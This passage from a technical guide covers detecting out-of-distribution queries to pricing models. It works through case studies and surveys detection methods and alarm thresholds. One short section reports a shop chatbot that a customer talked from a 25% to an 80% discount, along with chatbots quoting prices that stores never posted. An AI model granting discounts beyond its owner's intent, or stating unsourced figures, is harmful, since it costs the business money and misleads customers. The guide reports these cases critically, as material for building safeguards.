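Zillow Group, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018. The service, Zillow Offers, paid cash, renovated the homes and resold them. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter.

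The final write-downs for the year were smaller than expected from those figures. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports write-downs of $407.9 million, within a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million for the division that contained Zillow Offers. That division had already lost $320 million in 2020. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 2021 loss to a bad algorithm, because the write-downs equal a little under half of it and much of the rest came from selling costs, overheads, interest and the closure itself.

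On the Zillow Group (2021) earnings call that day, chief executive Rich Barton blamed forecasting. The business had to predict prices three to six months ahead, and it aimed to keep its profit or loss per home within two percentage points of break-even. Instead, it made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Barton said the forecasts had been too high and too low by much more than the company had modelled as possible.

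Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said that the forecasts had not kept up with the rapid price growth early in the year, and that growth then slowed sharply in the second half. Prices were still rising, but more slowly than Zillow had assumed in its offers. Of the five kinds of OOD query, this was a changed relation between inputs and price. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the homes themselves were unusual, so a check on floor area or number of bedrooms would have passed them.

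Zillow's published accuracy figures for the Zestimate, its public home valuation, would not have revealed the problem either. The *Form 10-K* gives a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes, but Zillow Offers depended on prices several months later.

Selection probably added to the losses, although the company's documents don't measure it. If errors for unlisted homes were normal, a median error of 7.26% would correspond to a σ of about 10.8%. A buyer who offered fully informed owners the estimated price would overpay by about 8.6%, or $33,000 on a home at the service's average selling price of $387,600. Zillow also used pricing analysts, and owners are never fully informed, so the true effect was probably smaller, but it could still have been large for a business that aimed to stay within two points of break-even. Barton said that only about 10% of serious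 sellers who asked for an offer ended up selling to Zillow, so selection could have been substantial.

Management decisions also mattered. Parker said that the company chose to speed up its purchases after a good first quarter. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), partly because it had overestimated how quickly it could renovate and resell them. The delay left the unsold homes exposed to the forecasting error for longer.

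Investors who sued the company allege that a programme called "Project Ketchup" let managers raise the algorithm's offers by up to 7%, according to court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a petition to the Supreme Court. They allege that purchases then more than doubled in a single quarter. In the invented town, adding 7% of the average price to every offer would raise the share of owners who accept from 50% to 76% and the average overpayment from $32,000 to about $45,000.

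No court has yet tested these allegations at trial. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision that lets the investors sue as a group, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a page by WLF, a legal foundation that had supported Zillow in the case. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027. If the investors are right, Zillow paid part of the excess deliberately, and the case shows less about pricing models than people often assume.

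Two checks on outcomes could have caught the problem earlier. If more owners than usual accept, the offers may have become too generous, and the change is visible months before resale prices are. Comparing the first resale prices with Zillow's forecasts for the same homes gives slower but firmer evidence. Either check could trigger an automatic limit on new purchases. Speed matters because most of the losses Zillow expected in the fourth quarter came from homes it had already contracted to buy by the end of September.

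Barton did not think better monitoring would have saved the business. He said the company could fix its forecasts in most markets, but that the capital at risk would still have been too large at ten or twenty times the size.

### The negative oil price

A crude oil futures contract commits its holder to buy oil at an agreed price on a later date. On 20 April 2020, a US contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel, which meant holders were paying others to take it. The standard formulas for pricing options on oil futures could not take a negative price as an input.

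A call option gives its owner the right to buy the futures contract at a fixed strike price K. The Black 76 formula values it by assuming that the futures price F moves in percentages. A price that only ever moves by percentages can come very close to zero but can't go below it. The formula depends on the quantity

d₁ = (ln(F/K) + v²T/2) / (v√T)

where v is the volatility in percentage terms and T the time left. If F is −$5 and K is $5, the formula needs the logarithm of −1, which is not a real number. Whaley's formula, for options that the owner can exercise early, makes the same assumption about prices.

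The Bachelier model assumes that the price moves in dollars, so a fall from $2 to −$3 is a change like any other. Ignoring interest, its value for the call is

call = (F − K)N(d) + b√T × n(d), with d = (F − K)/(b√T)

Here b is the volatility in dollars, N is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d, and n is the height of the normal curve at d. The option is worth about $0.83 when F is −$5, K is $5 and b√T is $10.

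Small positive prices were more dangerous than inputs that make the formula fail, because Black 76 still returns an ordinary-looking number for them and the error is harder to notice. At a futures price of $2, it values the right to sell at $2 as if it could never pay more than $2. At the 20 April settlement price of −$37.63, that right would have paid $39.63.

The exchange operator, CME Group, had prepared for negative prices. On 8 April, its clearing house, CME Clearing (2020), announced that it might switch to the Bachelier model if oil futures settled between $8 and $11 a barrel. That range was well above zero, where the old formulas still gave answers. A week later, CME Group (2020) invited firms to test negative prices in a copy of its systems. The clearing house announced the switch on 21 April, the day after prices went negative, and applied it from the following evening (CME Clearing,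 *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model*, 2020). It returned to the older formulas on 31 August (CME Clearing, *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology*, 2020).

CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order by the US regulator of futures markets, describes two separate faults at a broker that was not ready for the negative prices. The broker's data feed rejected the prices as errors, so customers could not see them, place orders at negative prices or sell their positions once the price was below zero. The system that valued customers' accounts never received the prices either, so it overstated the accounts' value and did not close positions that it would normally have closed.

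The second fault was in the deposit required for a new position. The broker normally asked for $8,462.50 per contract, but its software capped the deposit at the contract's full value. That cap makes sense only if prices can't fall below zero, because otherwise a buyer can lose more than the price paid. At $2.50 a barrel, a contract for 1,000 barrels needed a deposit of $2,500, so a customer could buy more than three times as many contracts with the same money. A customer who bought at that price and held to settlement lost $40,130 per contract.

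Customers lost more than $82.57 million. Interactive Brokers compensated them and paid a penalty of $1.75 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The broker had known that negative prices were possible and was testing changes to its software, but had not deployed them.

The oil price was outside the known range, and the data feed treated it as a wrong entry. The range check did flag a value unlike any before it, but the rest of the system then failed by carrying on without the rejected price. A single negative price might well be a typing error, but the negative prices lasted for 22 minutes. A rule that stopped new orders and alerted a person after repeated rejections could have limited the damage. Running a made-up negative price through the whole system beforehand would have exposed the faulty data feed, and a test that included new orders could have exposed the deposit rule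 too.

### Prices set by agents since 2025

Well-documented cases of an AI agent setting a bad price on an unfamiliar input are hard to find. *Искусственная помощь* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости, describes the closest recent example, at a small British online shop. The shop's chatbot had answered customers' questions at night for six months without trouble. In February 2026, a customer asked for a discount instead, and within about an hour the chatbot had raised its offer from 25% to 80%. The customer ordered goods worth £8,000 and paid 20% of the price. The owner cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue.

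The newspaper does not name the shop, so the story is weak evidence. If it is accurate, the request was unlike the product questions the chatbot had handled before, although no regression model was involved. If the shop's ordinary software, rather than the language model, had enforced a maximum discount, the customer could not have exceeded it whatever they wrote.

A larger pricing error at the Italian retailer MediaWorld has no known link to AI. In November 2025, its website offered an iPad Air for $17 instead of $1,012. SlashGear's *Retailer Accidentally Sells iPads For Dollars, Begs Customers For Returns* reports that the mistake went undiscovered for 11 days but does not give the cause, which may have been a typing error. A rule that holds back any overnight price cut of more than, say, 50% would catch both a typing error and a faulty model.

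There is somewhat better evidence that chatbots state prices they have no good source for. BeSeenByAI, a company that sells services to make websites more visible to AI systems, asked three chatbots for the prices of 136 businesses whose websites showed none. The News' *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* reports that 78.5% of the answers still contained a price. Some of these may have been correct, since the chatbots could search other websites. But when the researchers checked 38 cases where the chatbots had given different figures, they found ten wrong prices and six that belonged to another business with the same name. The chatbots were quoting prices, not setting them, but an agent that passed such a figure to a pricing model as a competitor's price would give the model a wrong input that could easily lie within its training range. Requiring a link to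 the page that shows the price would catch many of these errors before they reached the model.

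## Detecting a query the model cannot support

A detector is a rule that scores how unlike the training data each query is. Detectors range in compute from those that need only a list of the values in the training records to those that need a second trained model. A high score means that the training data give little support for the model's price, not that the price is wrong. "Setting the alarm and testing it" covers how high a score should trigger an alarm.

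### Checks on single values

The simplest check takes the raw query and confirms that every required field has a value of the right type and that every category appears in the training data. It returns either a pass or the name of the faulty field. Without this check, the model may return a price for a faulty query. XGBoost, for example, accepts missing values and sends them down a default branch at each test, so an agent that leaves out the floor area still gets a number. The model may also price an unknown category. Builders often turn the property type into columns of zeros and ones, with one column for each type except the first, which is all zeros. If the software also encodes an unknown type as all zeros, the model prices a houseboat as if it were the first type, perhaps a flat.

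A unit check converts a suspicious value from the most likely wrong unit and tests whether the result would be ordinary. An entry of 1,292 m² becomes 120 m² if the number is read as square feet, which is strong evidence of a unit error. An entry of 400 m² becomes 37 m², but both are outside the range of the records, so only the person who typed it can say which unit they meant.

A range check compares each input with its lowest and highest values in the training data. Its output should give the input's name, its value and the limit it crossed ("floor area 400, highest recorded 200"), because an agent can act on that more easily than on a score alone. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) argues that models often extrapolate without notice, and asks along which dimension they do so, giving the example of a patient older than anyone in the training data. A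 range check can identify that dimension, but it tests only one input at a time.

The limits have to come from the records, because the form allows values that no record has, such as a PitchCraft score of 1. These limits will also flag some ordinary homes. If new homes come from the same market as the 100 recorded ones, about 2 in 101 will be smaller than the smallest recorded home or larger than the largest.

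A range check misses a typing error that stays within the range, such as 102 for 120. It also misses gaps in the data and unseen combinations of values, a weakness that *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) points out in the limits map-makers commonly use.

### Distance from the average home

Suppose the recorded homes have three bedrooms on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that floor area and bedrooms have a correlation of 0.8. Two owners ask about five-bedroom homes, one of 75 m² and the other of 165 m². Taken one input at a time, these homes are equally unusual, because each floor area is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of 120 m² and five bedrooms is 2 standard deviations above the mean. But larger homes usually have more bedrooms, so only the 75 m² home has an unusual combination of floor area and bedrooms.

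The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. With two inputs, its square is

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from the two means in standard deviations and r is the correlation. For the 75 m² home, z₁ is −1.5 and z₂ is 2, so D² = (2.25 + 4.8 + 4)/0.36 = 30.7. For the 165 m² home, z₁ is 1.5, the middle term changes sign, and D² = (2.25 − 4.8 + 4)/0.36 = 4.0. If the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, 99% of homes have a D² below 9.2. The check therefore flags the small home and passes the large one.

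An agent can also explain this result to a customer. Given the correlation, homes of 75 m² have 1.8 bedrooms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Five bedrooms is 5.3 standard deviations above that average, which accounts for 28.4 of the 30.7. The remaining 2.25 comes from the small floor area.

With more inputs, the formula becomes D² = (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m), where x is the list of inputs, m is the list of their means and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances. The leverage derived in "What different models return outside their data" is the same measure on another scale, h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1). With 100 sales, the leverage is 0.32 for the 75 m² home and 0.05 for the 165 m² one. A builder with a linear model can therefore use whichever figure the software reports.

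Both figures measure distance from the average, so they can miss an unsupported query when there are no data near the average. Suppose half the homes in a town measure about 90 m² and the other half about 150 m². The mean is 120 m² and the standard deviation is 30 m², as in the earlier example. A 120 m² home has a distance of zero, the best possible score, although no home like it has ever been sold in this town.

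A single extreme record can also make unusual queries look typical. Without the $250 million client, the mean revenue in PitchCraft's records would fall from $8.1 million to $4.6 million and the standard deviation from $30.8 million to about $9.5 million. A new client with $60 million in revenue would then be 5.8 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.7. Builders can reduce this problem by using estimates of the mean and spread that give less weight to extreme records.

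Irrelevant inputs make an unusual query harder to detect. Suppose a company in a much larger market adds 100 inputs that are uncorrelated with the first two, and the 75 m² home has ordinary values for all of them. Each adds 1 to D² on average, bringing the total to about 131. The 99% cut-off for 102 inputs is 138, so the home now usually passes, even though its first two inputs are as unusual as before.

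### The convex hull

With one input, the convex hull of the training data is the training range. With more inputs, a query is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training cases, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A home of 150 m² with four bedrooms is inside if the training data include one of 130 m² with three and one of 170 m² with five, because it is the average of the two. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) turns the search for such weights into a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. If the programme has no solution, the query is outside the hull.

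The hull can also limit a search. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) concerns programs that use a fitted model to search for the best inputs, much like the agent that recommended a 200 m² extension. Requiring the answer to stay inside the hull would have ruled out the 400 m² home. According to the paper, this requirement can take a lot of computation when there are many records. The paper also describes an enlarged hull, with a margin around the data, for cases where the original would be too strict.

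With many inputs, requiring a query to fall inside the convex hull of the training data is nearly always too strict. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. They also tested image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a million training images, 90% of ImageNet's test images were inside the hull when they used 10 randomly chosen features, 26% when they used 20, and 1% when they used 30.

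In high dimensions, most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. Shrinking a square by 10% in each direction removes 19% of its area, but shrinking a 30-dimensional cube the same way removes 96% of its volume. Most new points therefore land in the outer layer, where training points rarely surround them.

A query can still fall outside the hull when the data vary in only a few ways. Suppose a model takes both the floor area of a home and the square of that area as inputs. On a chart of these two inputs, all homes lie on a curve that always bends the same way, and no point on such a curve is inside a hull made from other points on it. A home of 120.5 m² is therefore outside the hull unless the records contain a home of exactly that size. Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with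 a curve in several dimensions. The effect depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the data, so adding a column with the floor area in square feet would not make it worse.

They conclude that being outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will perform well, since image models are accurate even though nearly all their test images are outside it. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, instead found most test images inside the hull after compressing the activity of a network's last hidden layer into a few dimensions. But he too concludes that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

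For a pricing model with two or three inputs and a few hundred records, the hull remains a reasonable check for extrapolation. A builder can test whether it is too strict by removing each record in turn and counting how many fall outside the hull of the others. If half do, the hull would reject about half of ordinary customers. Even a hull that passes this test can contain large regions with no records.

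### Distance to the nearest record

A more direct check measures how far the query is from the closest training case. Meyer and Pebesma developed a version for ecological maps, where researchers train a model at a few sampling sites and then predict for a whole continent. Their dissimilarity index starts by putting every input on the scale of its standard deviation. It then multiplies each input by its importance in the model, for instance by how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that column. The index for a query is

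DI = (distance to the nearest training case) / (average distance between training cases)

A DI of 0 means that the query exactly matches a training case, and a DI above 1 means that its distance to the nearest training case is greater than the average distance between two training cases.

In the earlier example of a 75 m² home with five bedrooms, the nearest recorded home might have 108 m² and four bedrooms. The two homes differ by 1.1 standard deviations in floor area and 1 in bedrooms. If both inputs have equal weight, the distance between the homes is √(1.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.5. The average distance between two recorded homes is about 1.7, so the DI is 1.5 / 1.7, or about 0.9. Most recorded homes have a much closer neighbour, with a DI nearer 0.1.

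Meyer and Pebesma define the area of applicability as the region where the index stays within a limit. To set the limit, they measure how far each training case is from the nearest case in a different cross-validation fold, remove outliers, and take the highest remaining value. The model's cross-validation error should then hold, on average, for queries within the limit.

They tested this on 972 simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. In their main example, they trained a random forest on 50 sites to predict a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1. Its root mean square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.44 outside it. The index correlated with the size of the error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights.

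The index is much worse at ranking queries inside the area. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error there, the estimates had an average R² of only 0.21 across the simulations. The simulated maps are also an easy case, because the inputs fully determine the answer and most errors come from gaps in the data. House prices have a scatter of $40,000 unrelated to unusual inputs, so the index would track the error less closely.

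One weakness is that the nearest case may be the only one nearby. In PitchCraft's data, a client with $240 million in revenue would look familiar because of the single client with $250 million. The nearest case may also be an error. If somebody entered a 400-square-foot studio into the training data as 400 m², every 400 m² mansion would have a close match.

Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count how many training cases lie within Meyer and Pebesma's limit. They simulated two maps, each with 100 sampling sites, and estimated the prediction error separately from the dissimilarity index and from the count. For randomly placed sites, the R² of the estimates was 0.57 with the index and 0.74 with the count. For clustered sites, it was 0.40 with the index and 0.71 with the count. The count takes long to compute for large datasets,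 but it takes almost no time for 100 homes.

The choice of scale also matters. In a preprint of their paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) note that taking the logarithm of an input leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but strongly affects the area of applicability. When PitchCraft measures revenue in dollars, clients with $100,000 and $1 million are only 0.03 standard deviations apart, while clients with $150 million and $250 million are 3.2 apart. On a logarithmic scale, the two small clients are much further apart than the two large ones, because their revenues differ by a factor of ten and the large clients' revenues differ by a factor of less than two. The builder has to decide which scale reflects real similarity between clients.

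Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem with the importance weights. Because larger homes in the records tend to have more bedrooms, a model can predict well from floor area alone and may give the number of bedrooms almost no importance. The nearest neighbour of the small five-bedroom home is then another 75 m² home, however many bedrooms it has, and the DI drops almost to zero. The weights correctly describe what affects the model's output, but if the number of bedrooms affects the price of a boarding house, they keep the DI from detecting the input that makes the query unusual.

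*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes free software for calculating the index, the area of applicability and the count. The software can also use Mahalanobis distance instead of Euclidean distance. With equal weights, this change would raise the small home's DI from about 0.9 to about 1.9, because its nearest neighbour is larger but has fewer bedrooms, and larger homes usually have more.

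### Density estimates and isolation forests

A kernel density estimate places a small hill over every training case and adds up their heights at the query. With one input, the formula is

density at x = (1/(nb)) × [K((x − x₁)/b) + … + K((x − xₙ)/b)]

K is the shape of each hill (usually a normal curve), n is the number of training cases, and the bandwidth b sets the width of each hill. Dividing by nb makes the total area under the hills 1. Low density means few similar cases. In the town with homes of about 90 and 150 m², a bandwidth of 10 m² makes the density at 120 m² only 2% of that at 90 m², so the method finds the gap that Mahalanobis distance missed. With a bandwidth of 30 m², however, the hills from both sides overlap so much that the density at 120 m² is slightly higher than at 90 m², so the method misses the gap. Schumacher and colleagues add that the method becomes impractical with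 many inputs, because the computing time and memory it needs grow rapidly.

An isolation forest measures how easily a case can be separated from the others. Each tree picks an input at random, splits the data at a random point between that input's lowest and highest remaining values, and repeats this until every case is alone. Unusual cases end up alone after few splits. If L is the average number of splits for a query, its score is 2^(−L/c), where c is the number expected for an ordinary case, about 8.4 with 100 records. A query that averages 8.4 splits scores 0.5, and one that averages three scores 0.78. The method is fast, needs no measure of distance and works with many inputs.

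An isolation forest, like a tree-based pricing model, cannot distinguish between values beyond the range of its training data. All its splits lie between the lowest and highest recorded values, so homes of 400 m² and 4,000 m² both follow the same path as the largest recorded home with the same number of bedrooms. If the anomaly-score limit accepts that recorded home, it also accepts the other two, so a builder who uses an isolation forest still needs a range check.

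### Disagreement between models

Other detectors use the pricing model itself. The simplest trains several versions of it, with different random starting numbers or different samples of the records, and uses the standard deviation of their predictions as the score. Neural networks suit this check. If two networks agree at 200 m², but above that size one adds $2,500 per square metre and the other adds $3,500, their predictions differ by $10,000 at 210 m² and by $200,000 at 400 m². The score grows with the distance from 200 m², although both predictions for the 400 m² home are well above its true price of $950,000.

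Disagreement among trees does not grow in this way. Suppose five trees return $638,000, $645,000, $650,000, $655,000 and $662,000 for a 200 m² home. Each tree repeats its own value for homes larger than any in the records, so the standard deviation is still about $8,000 at 400 m² or 4,000 m². If that is too small to trigger an alarm for the largest recorded home, it is too small for any larger home. Meyer and Pebesma show this with a forest whose prediction interval keeps a constant width beyond the data. In their simulated map of Europe, the places where the 500 trees disagreed did not match the places where the forest was wrong.

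Trees can still give different prices for an unseen combination of inputs. A tree that splits mainly on floor area prices the five-bedroom, 75 m² home like other small homes, at about $275,000. A tree that splits mainly on bedrooms returns about $554,000, because the five-bedroom homes in the records average 168 m². A random forest usually contains both kinds of tree, because it considers only a random selection of inputs at each split. In XGBoost, the price is the sum of all the trees' outputs, so a builder would need to train several complete models and compare their prices.

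Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so a method called local ensembles approximates an ensemble using a single trained network. It finds changes to the network's parameters that hardly affect its fit to the training data, then measures how much those changes would alter the prediction for the query. If the prediction would change a lot, the training data do not determine it.

Suppose a linear pricing model is trained on records in which every extra 30 m² comes with exactly one more bedroom. Adding $1,000 per square metre and subtracting $30,000 per bedroom, both measured from the averages, would not change its prediction for any recorded home. But the same change would lower the price of the home of 75 m² with five bedrooms by $105,000. Of this, $45,000 is because the home is 45 m² smaller than average, and $60,000 is because it has two more bedrooms than average. Both versions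 of the model fit the records equally well, so the data do not support one price over the other. Local ensembles use the curvature of the training error to find such changes. The method requires a model with smoothly adjustable parameters, so it does not work with trees.

### Gaussian process variance

A Gaussian process comes with its own detector. Its uncertainty about the typical price at x is

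v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

The first term is the uncertainty before any data. The second is the uncertainty that the data remove, which depends on the similarities k(x) between the query and the recorded homes, the similarities K among those homes, and the scatter σ². (I is the identity matrix.) The records remove nearly all of the uncertainty for a 120 m² home and practically none for the 400 m² home, where v(x) is at its maximum. A builder can use the share of uncertainty that remains as a score from 0 to 1. This score is no higher at 4,000 m² than at 400 m², but it levels off at its highest possible value, whereas the disagreement among trees levels off at an ordinary one.

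The variance formula does not use the recorded prices. As Schumacher and colleagues note for kriging, the version of this method that geographers use, the variance depends only on where the samples are and on the assumed pattern of similarity. It therefore measures distance from the data in units of the length scale. If the builder sets a length scale of 300 m², the model treats the 400 m² home as similar to homes in the data, and the variance gives little warning.

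### Distance in a network's hidden features

Distance between raw inputs is not very informative for photographs or text, because two pictures of the same house can differ in every pixel. Developers often measure Mahalanobis distance between the learned features in the network's last hidden layer instead. The formula is the same as for floor area and bedrooms, with the hidden features in place of x. Classifiers usually compute the distance to each class's mean and take the smallest, but a regression model can use a single mean because it has no classes.

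The network may not have learned the features that make an input unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its hidden features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, because nothing in the training had required it to tell them apart. A random dog image was farther from the training data than a random image from the three training classes only 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

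A network that prices homes from photographs could fail in the same way. If it has learned to judge size from the number of windows, a derelict factory might produce the same features as a large villa. Adding more hidden features doesn't solve this, because irrelevant ones make the distance less informative, as irrelevant columns do in a table. Li and colleagues improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the most informative directions. But they needed the unusual images to find those directions, and the directions that worked for one set of unusual images made detection worse on others.

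### The joint likelihood of input and prediction

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, check the input and the prediction together. Besides the regression model, they train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the pairs of inputs and true answers in the training data. For a new query x, the regression model first predicts ŷ. The diffusion model then estimates how likely the pair (x, ŷ) would be in the training data. The result splits into two parts:

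log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

The term p(x) is low for an unusual input, and p(ŷ | x) is low if the answer is unusual for that input.

For the invented town, a normal distribution can take the place of the diffusion model. Leaving out constants, a low likelihood then corresponds to a high value of

((x − 120)/30)² + ((ŷ − line)/40,000)²

where "line" is the price from the straight line. Suppose a faulty network returns $700,000 for a 120 m² home. Every check on the inputs passes, but homes of this size sell for around $410,000, so the score is (290,000/40,000)² = 52.6, far above the cut-off of 9.2. The joint likelihood can therefore catch a bad prediction for an ordinary home, which distance from the training inputs cannot do.

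Outside the data, the second term is itself an extrapolation. At 400 m², the straight line's prediction scores 87, all of it from the first term. The tree model's prediction of $650,000 scores 312 because it is also $600,000 below the line. Both predictions are wrong by $300,000. The check flags both, but the tree model's score is higher only because its prediction departs from the assumption that prices continue along the line.

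Raonić and colleagues tested their method on simulated waves and fluids, humidity forecasts from satellite data, and medical and other images. They report a strong correlation between low likelihood and large errors in all of these tests. In the wave experiment, the same diffusion model worked with four different regression network designs. They describe the mathematical link between likelihood and error as heuristic, and their argument for it depends on assumptions about how well the regression model generalises. They built the method for problems where each input and output is a whole image or field. A table with 70 records is far too small to train a diffusion model, so a company like PitchCraft would need a simpler density estimate for its input-output pairs.

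### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Li and colleagues object in principle to much of this field because its detectors don't test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Detectors based on hidden features test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and detectors based on uncertainty test whether the model is uncertain which answer to give. A model that separates cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, yet be uncertain about a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, ensembles and training on examples of unusual inputs don't remove this mismatch, and that methods that model the inputs directly also have limits.

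Their experiments use classifiers, mostly of images, and part of the problem is smaller for tabular data. A range check or Mahalanobis distance can be applied to the original columns, before a network has discarded any information. If the table has a column for bedrooms, the information that the flat has too many can't be lost in the way it was for the dogs. Neither method can detect the damage to the burnt house, because the table has no column for fire damage.

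A broker also has less interest in where an input comes from than in whether the price is right. Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, make this a task of its own. The user chooses the largest acceptable error ε and a probability γ, and the ideal detector flags a query if

P(error > ε, given x) > γ

The scatter in the invented town is the same everywhere, so if ε is $80,000, every home inside the training range has about a 5% chance of a larger error. A detector that sees only the floor area therefore cannot pick out the homes that the model will misprice. Altieri and colleagues point out that the problem has no useful solution when this probability is the same for all inputs.

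Outside the range of the training data, the probability of a large error still varies, but there are no data to estimate it. For the 400 m² home, the straight line's standard deviation of $55,000 implies a 15% chance of an error above $80,000, when the true chance is almost 100%. Altieri and colleagues' detectors learn the distribution of errors from the training data, so they are better suited to finding homes with unusually variable prices than to finding homes unlike any on record.

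Lu and Ishwaran (2025), in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*, try to flag a query only when its unusual values threaten the prediction. They accept that a query is harmless if it is unusual only in irrelevant inputs, such as a very high house number. Their method fits a random forest and selects the inputs that matter for the outcome. For each leaf that a query reaches, it removes the leaf's limits on one of these inputs at a time and records which training cases fall inside the enlarged region. The method treats cases that appear there for every important input as the query's neighbours, and its score measures how far the query is from them. They report consistent improvements over existing methods on simulated and real data.

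This method addresses the complaint about irrelevant features, but it depends on which inputs mattered in the training data. Suppose the broker adds a column for fire damage, and all 100 recorded homes have a zero in it. A column that never varies cannot help predict the price, so it has zero importance and the method ignores it. The burnt house then passes even though the agent has filled in the field correctly. A range check would flag it, so builders should run range checks on every column, including those the model does not use.

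No detector can reliably tell whether an unusual input will produce a wrong prediction. The two towns in the first section have identical sales but different prices for a 400 m² home, so any score computed from the sales and the query is the same in both. Meyer and Pebesma note that a map's prediction for a place very unlike its training data can still be accurate, but that nobody can know this in advance. An agent should therefore tell the owner that the records do not support a price for this home, but it has no grounds for saying that the price is wrong.

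For a tree model with a handful of inputs, a good starting set is a range check, Mahalanobis distance and a count of similar records. These run in a fraction of a second, and each catches the main cases the others miss. Detectors that need more computation are mainly worth using for networks that take images, text or very many inputs. None of the checks below can detect that a house has burnt if the data has no field for fire damage, or that a town's main employer has just closed.

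| Check | Suitable models | Queries it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, unit and category | All | Missing fields, unknown categories, most unit errors | Plausible typing errors |
| Range | All, above all tree models | Values beyond the records | Gaps and unseen combinations |
| Leverage or Mahalanobis distance | Linear models, and others with few numerical inputs | Distant values and unseen combinations | Gaps near the average; many irrelevant inputs |
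| Convex hull | Models with two or three inputs | Values and combinations beyond the edge of the data | Gaps; flags nearly everything when inputs are many |
| Nearest record and count of similar records | All that report the importance of inputs | Gaps, distant values, thinly covered regions | Depends on scales and weights |
| Kernel density | Models with few inputs | Gaps and unseen combinations | Depends on the bandwidth |
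| Isolation forest | Models with many inputs | Rare values and combinations | Same score for everything beyond the edge |
| Ensemble disagreement | Neural networks; forests for combinations only | Queries on which equally good models differ | Trees agree beyond the edge |
| Gaussian process variance | Gaussian processes | Distant values and gaps | Depends on the length scale |
| Local ensembles | Neural networks | Predictions that the data leave open | Does not work with trees |
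| Distance in hidden features | Networks for images or text | Inputs with unfamiliar learned features | Differences that the network has not learned |
| Joint likelihood | Networks with large training sets | Unusual inputs, and odd answers to ordinary inputs | Cost; extrapolates outside the data |

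## Setting the alarm and testing it

A Mahalanobis distance of 2.5 is of little use to an agent until the builder sets the alarm threshold. The builder can set it from the scores of ordinary homes, so that the false alarm rate (the share of ordinary queries flagged) is known.

### A threshold with a known false alarm rate

Suppose the broker obtains 199 more sales from the same town and uses them to train neither the pricing model nor the detector. These homes are the calibration set. For each new query, the broker counts the calibration homes that score at least as high and computes

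p = (1 + number of calibration homes scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

where n is 199. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse this number, the conformal p-value. An alarm with a 1% false alarm rate fires when p is at most 0.01, which here means that at most one calibration home scores as high as the query.

Suppose the score is the distance from the average floor area in standard deviations, and the two highest calibration scores are 2.9 and 2.6. A 400 m² home scores 9.3, higher than any calibration home, so p is 1/200, or 0.005, and the alarm is triggered. A 200 m² home scores 2.67. Only one calibration home scores higher, so p is 0.01, which also triggers the alarm. A 190 m² home scores 2.33. If four calibration homes score at least that high, p is 0.025 and the home passes.

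The rule works because an ordinary query is one more draw from the same market as the calibration homes. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 2/200 chance of ranking in the top two. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as the calibration homes weren't used to train the detector. A detector scores its training homes as more familiar than new ones. For example, a training home's distance to the nearest training record is zero.

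The p-value gives no information about how many OOD queries the alarm catches. A detector that scored homes at random would also have a 1% false alarm rate, but it would catch only 1% of the OOD queries.

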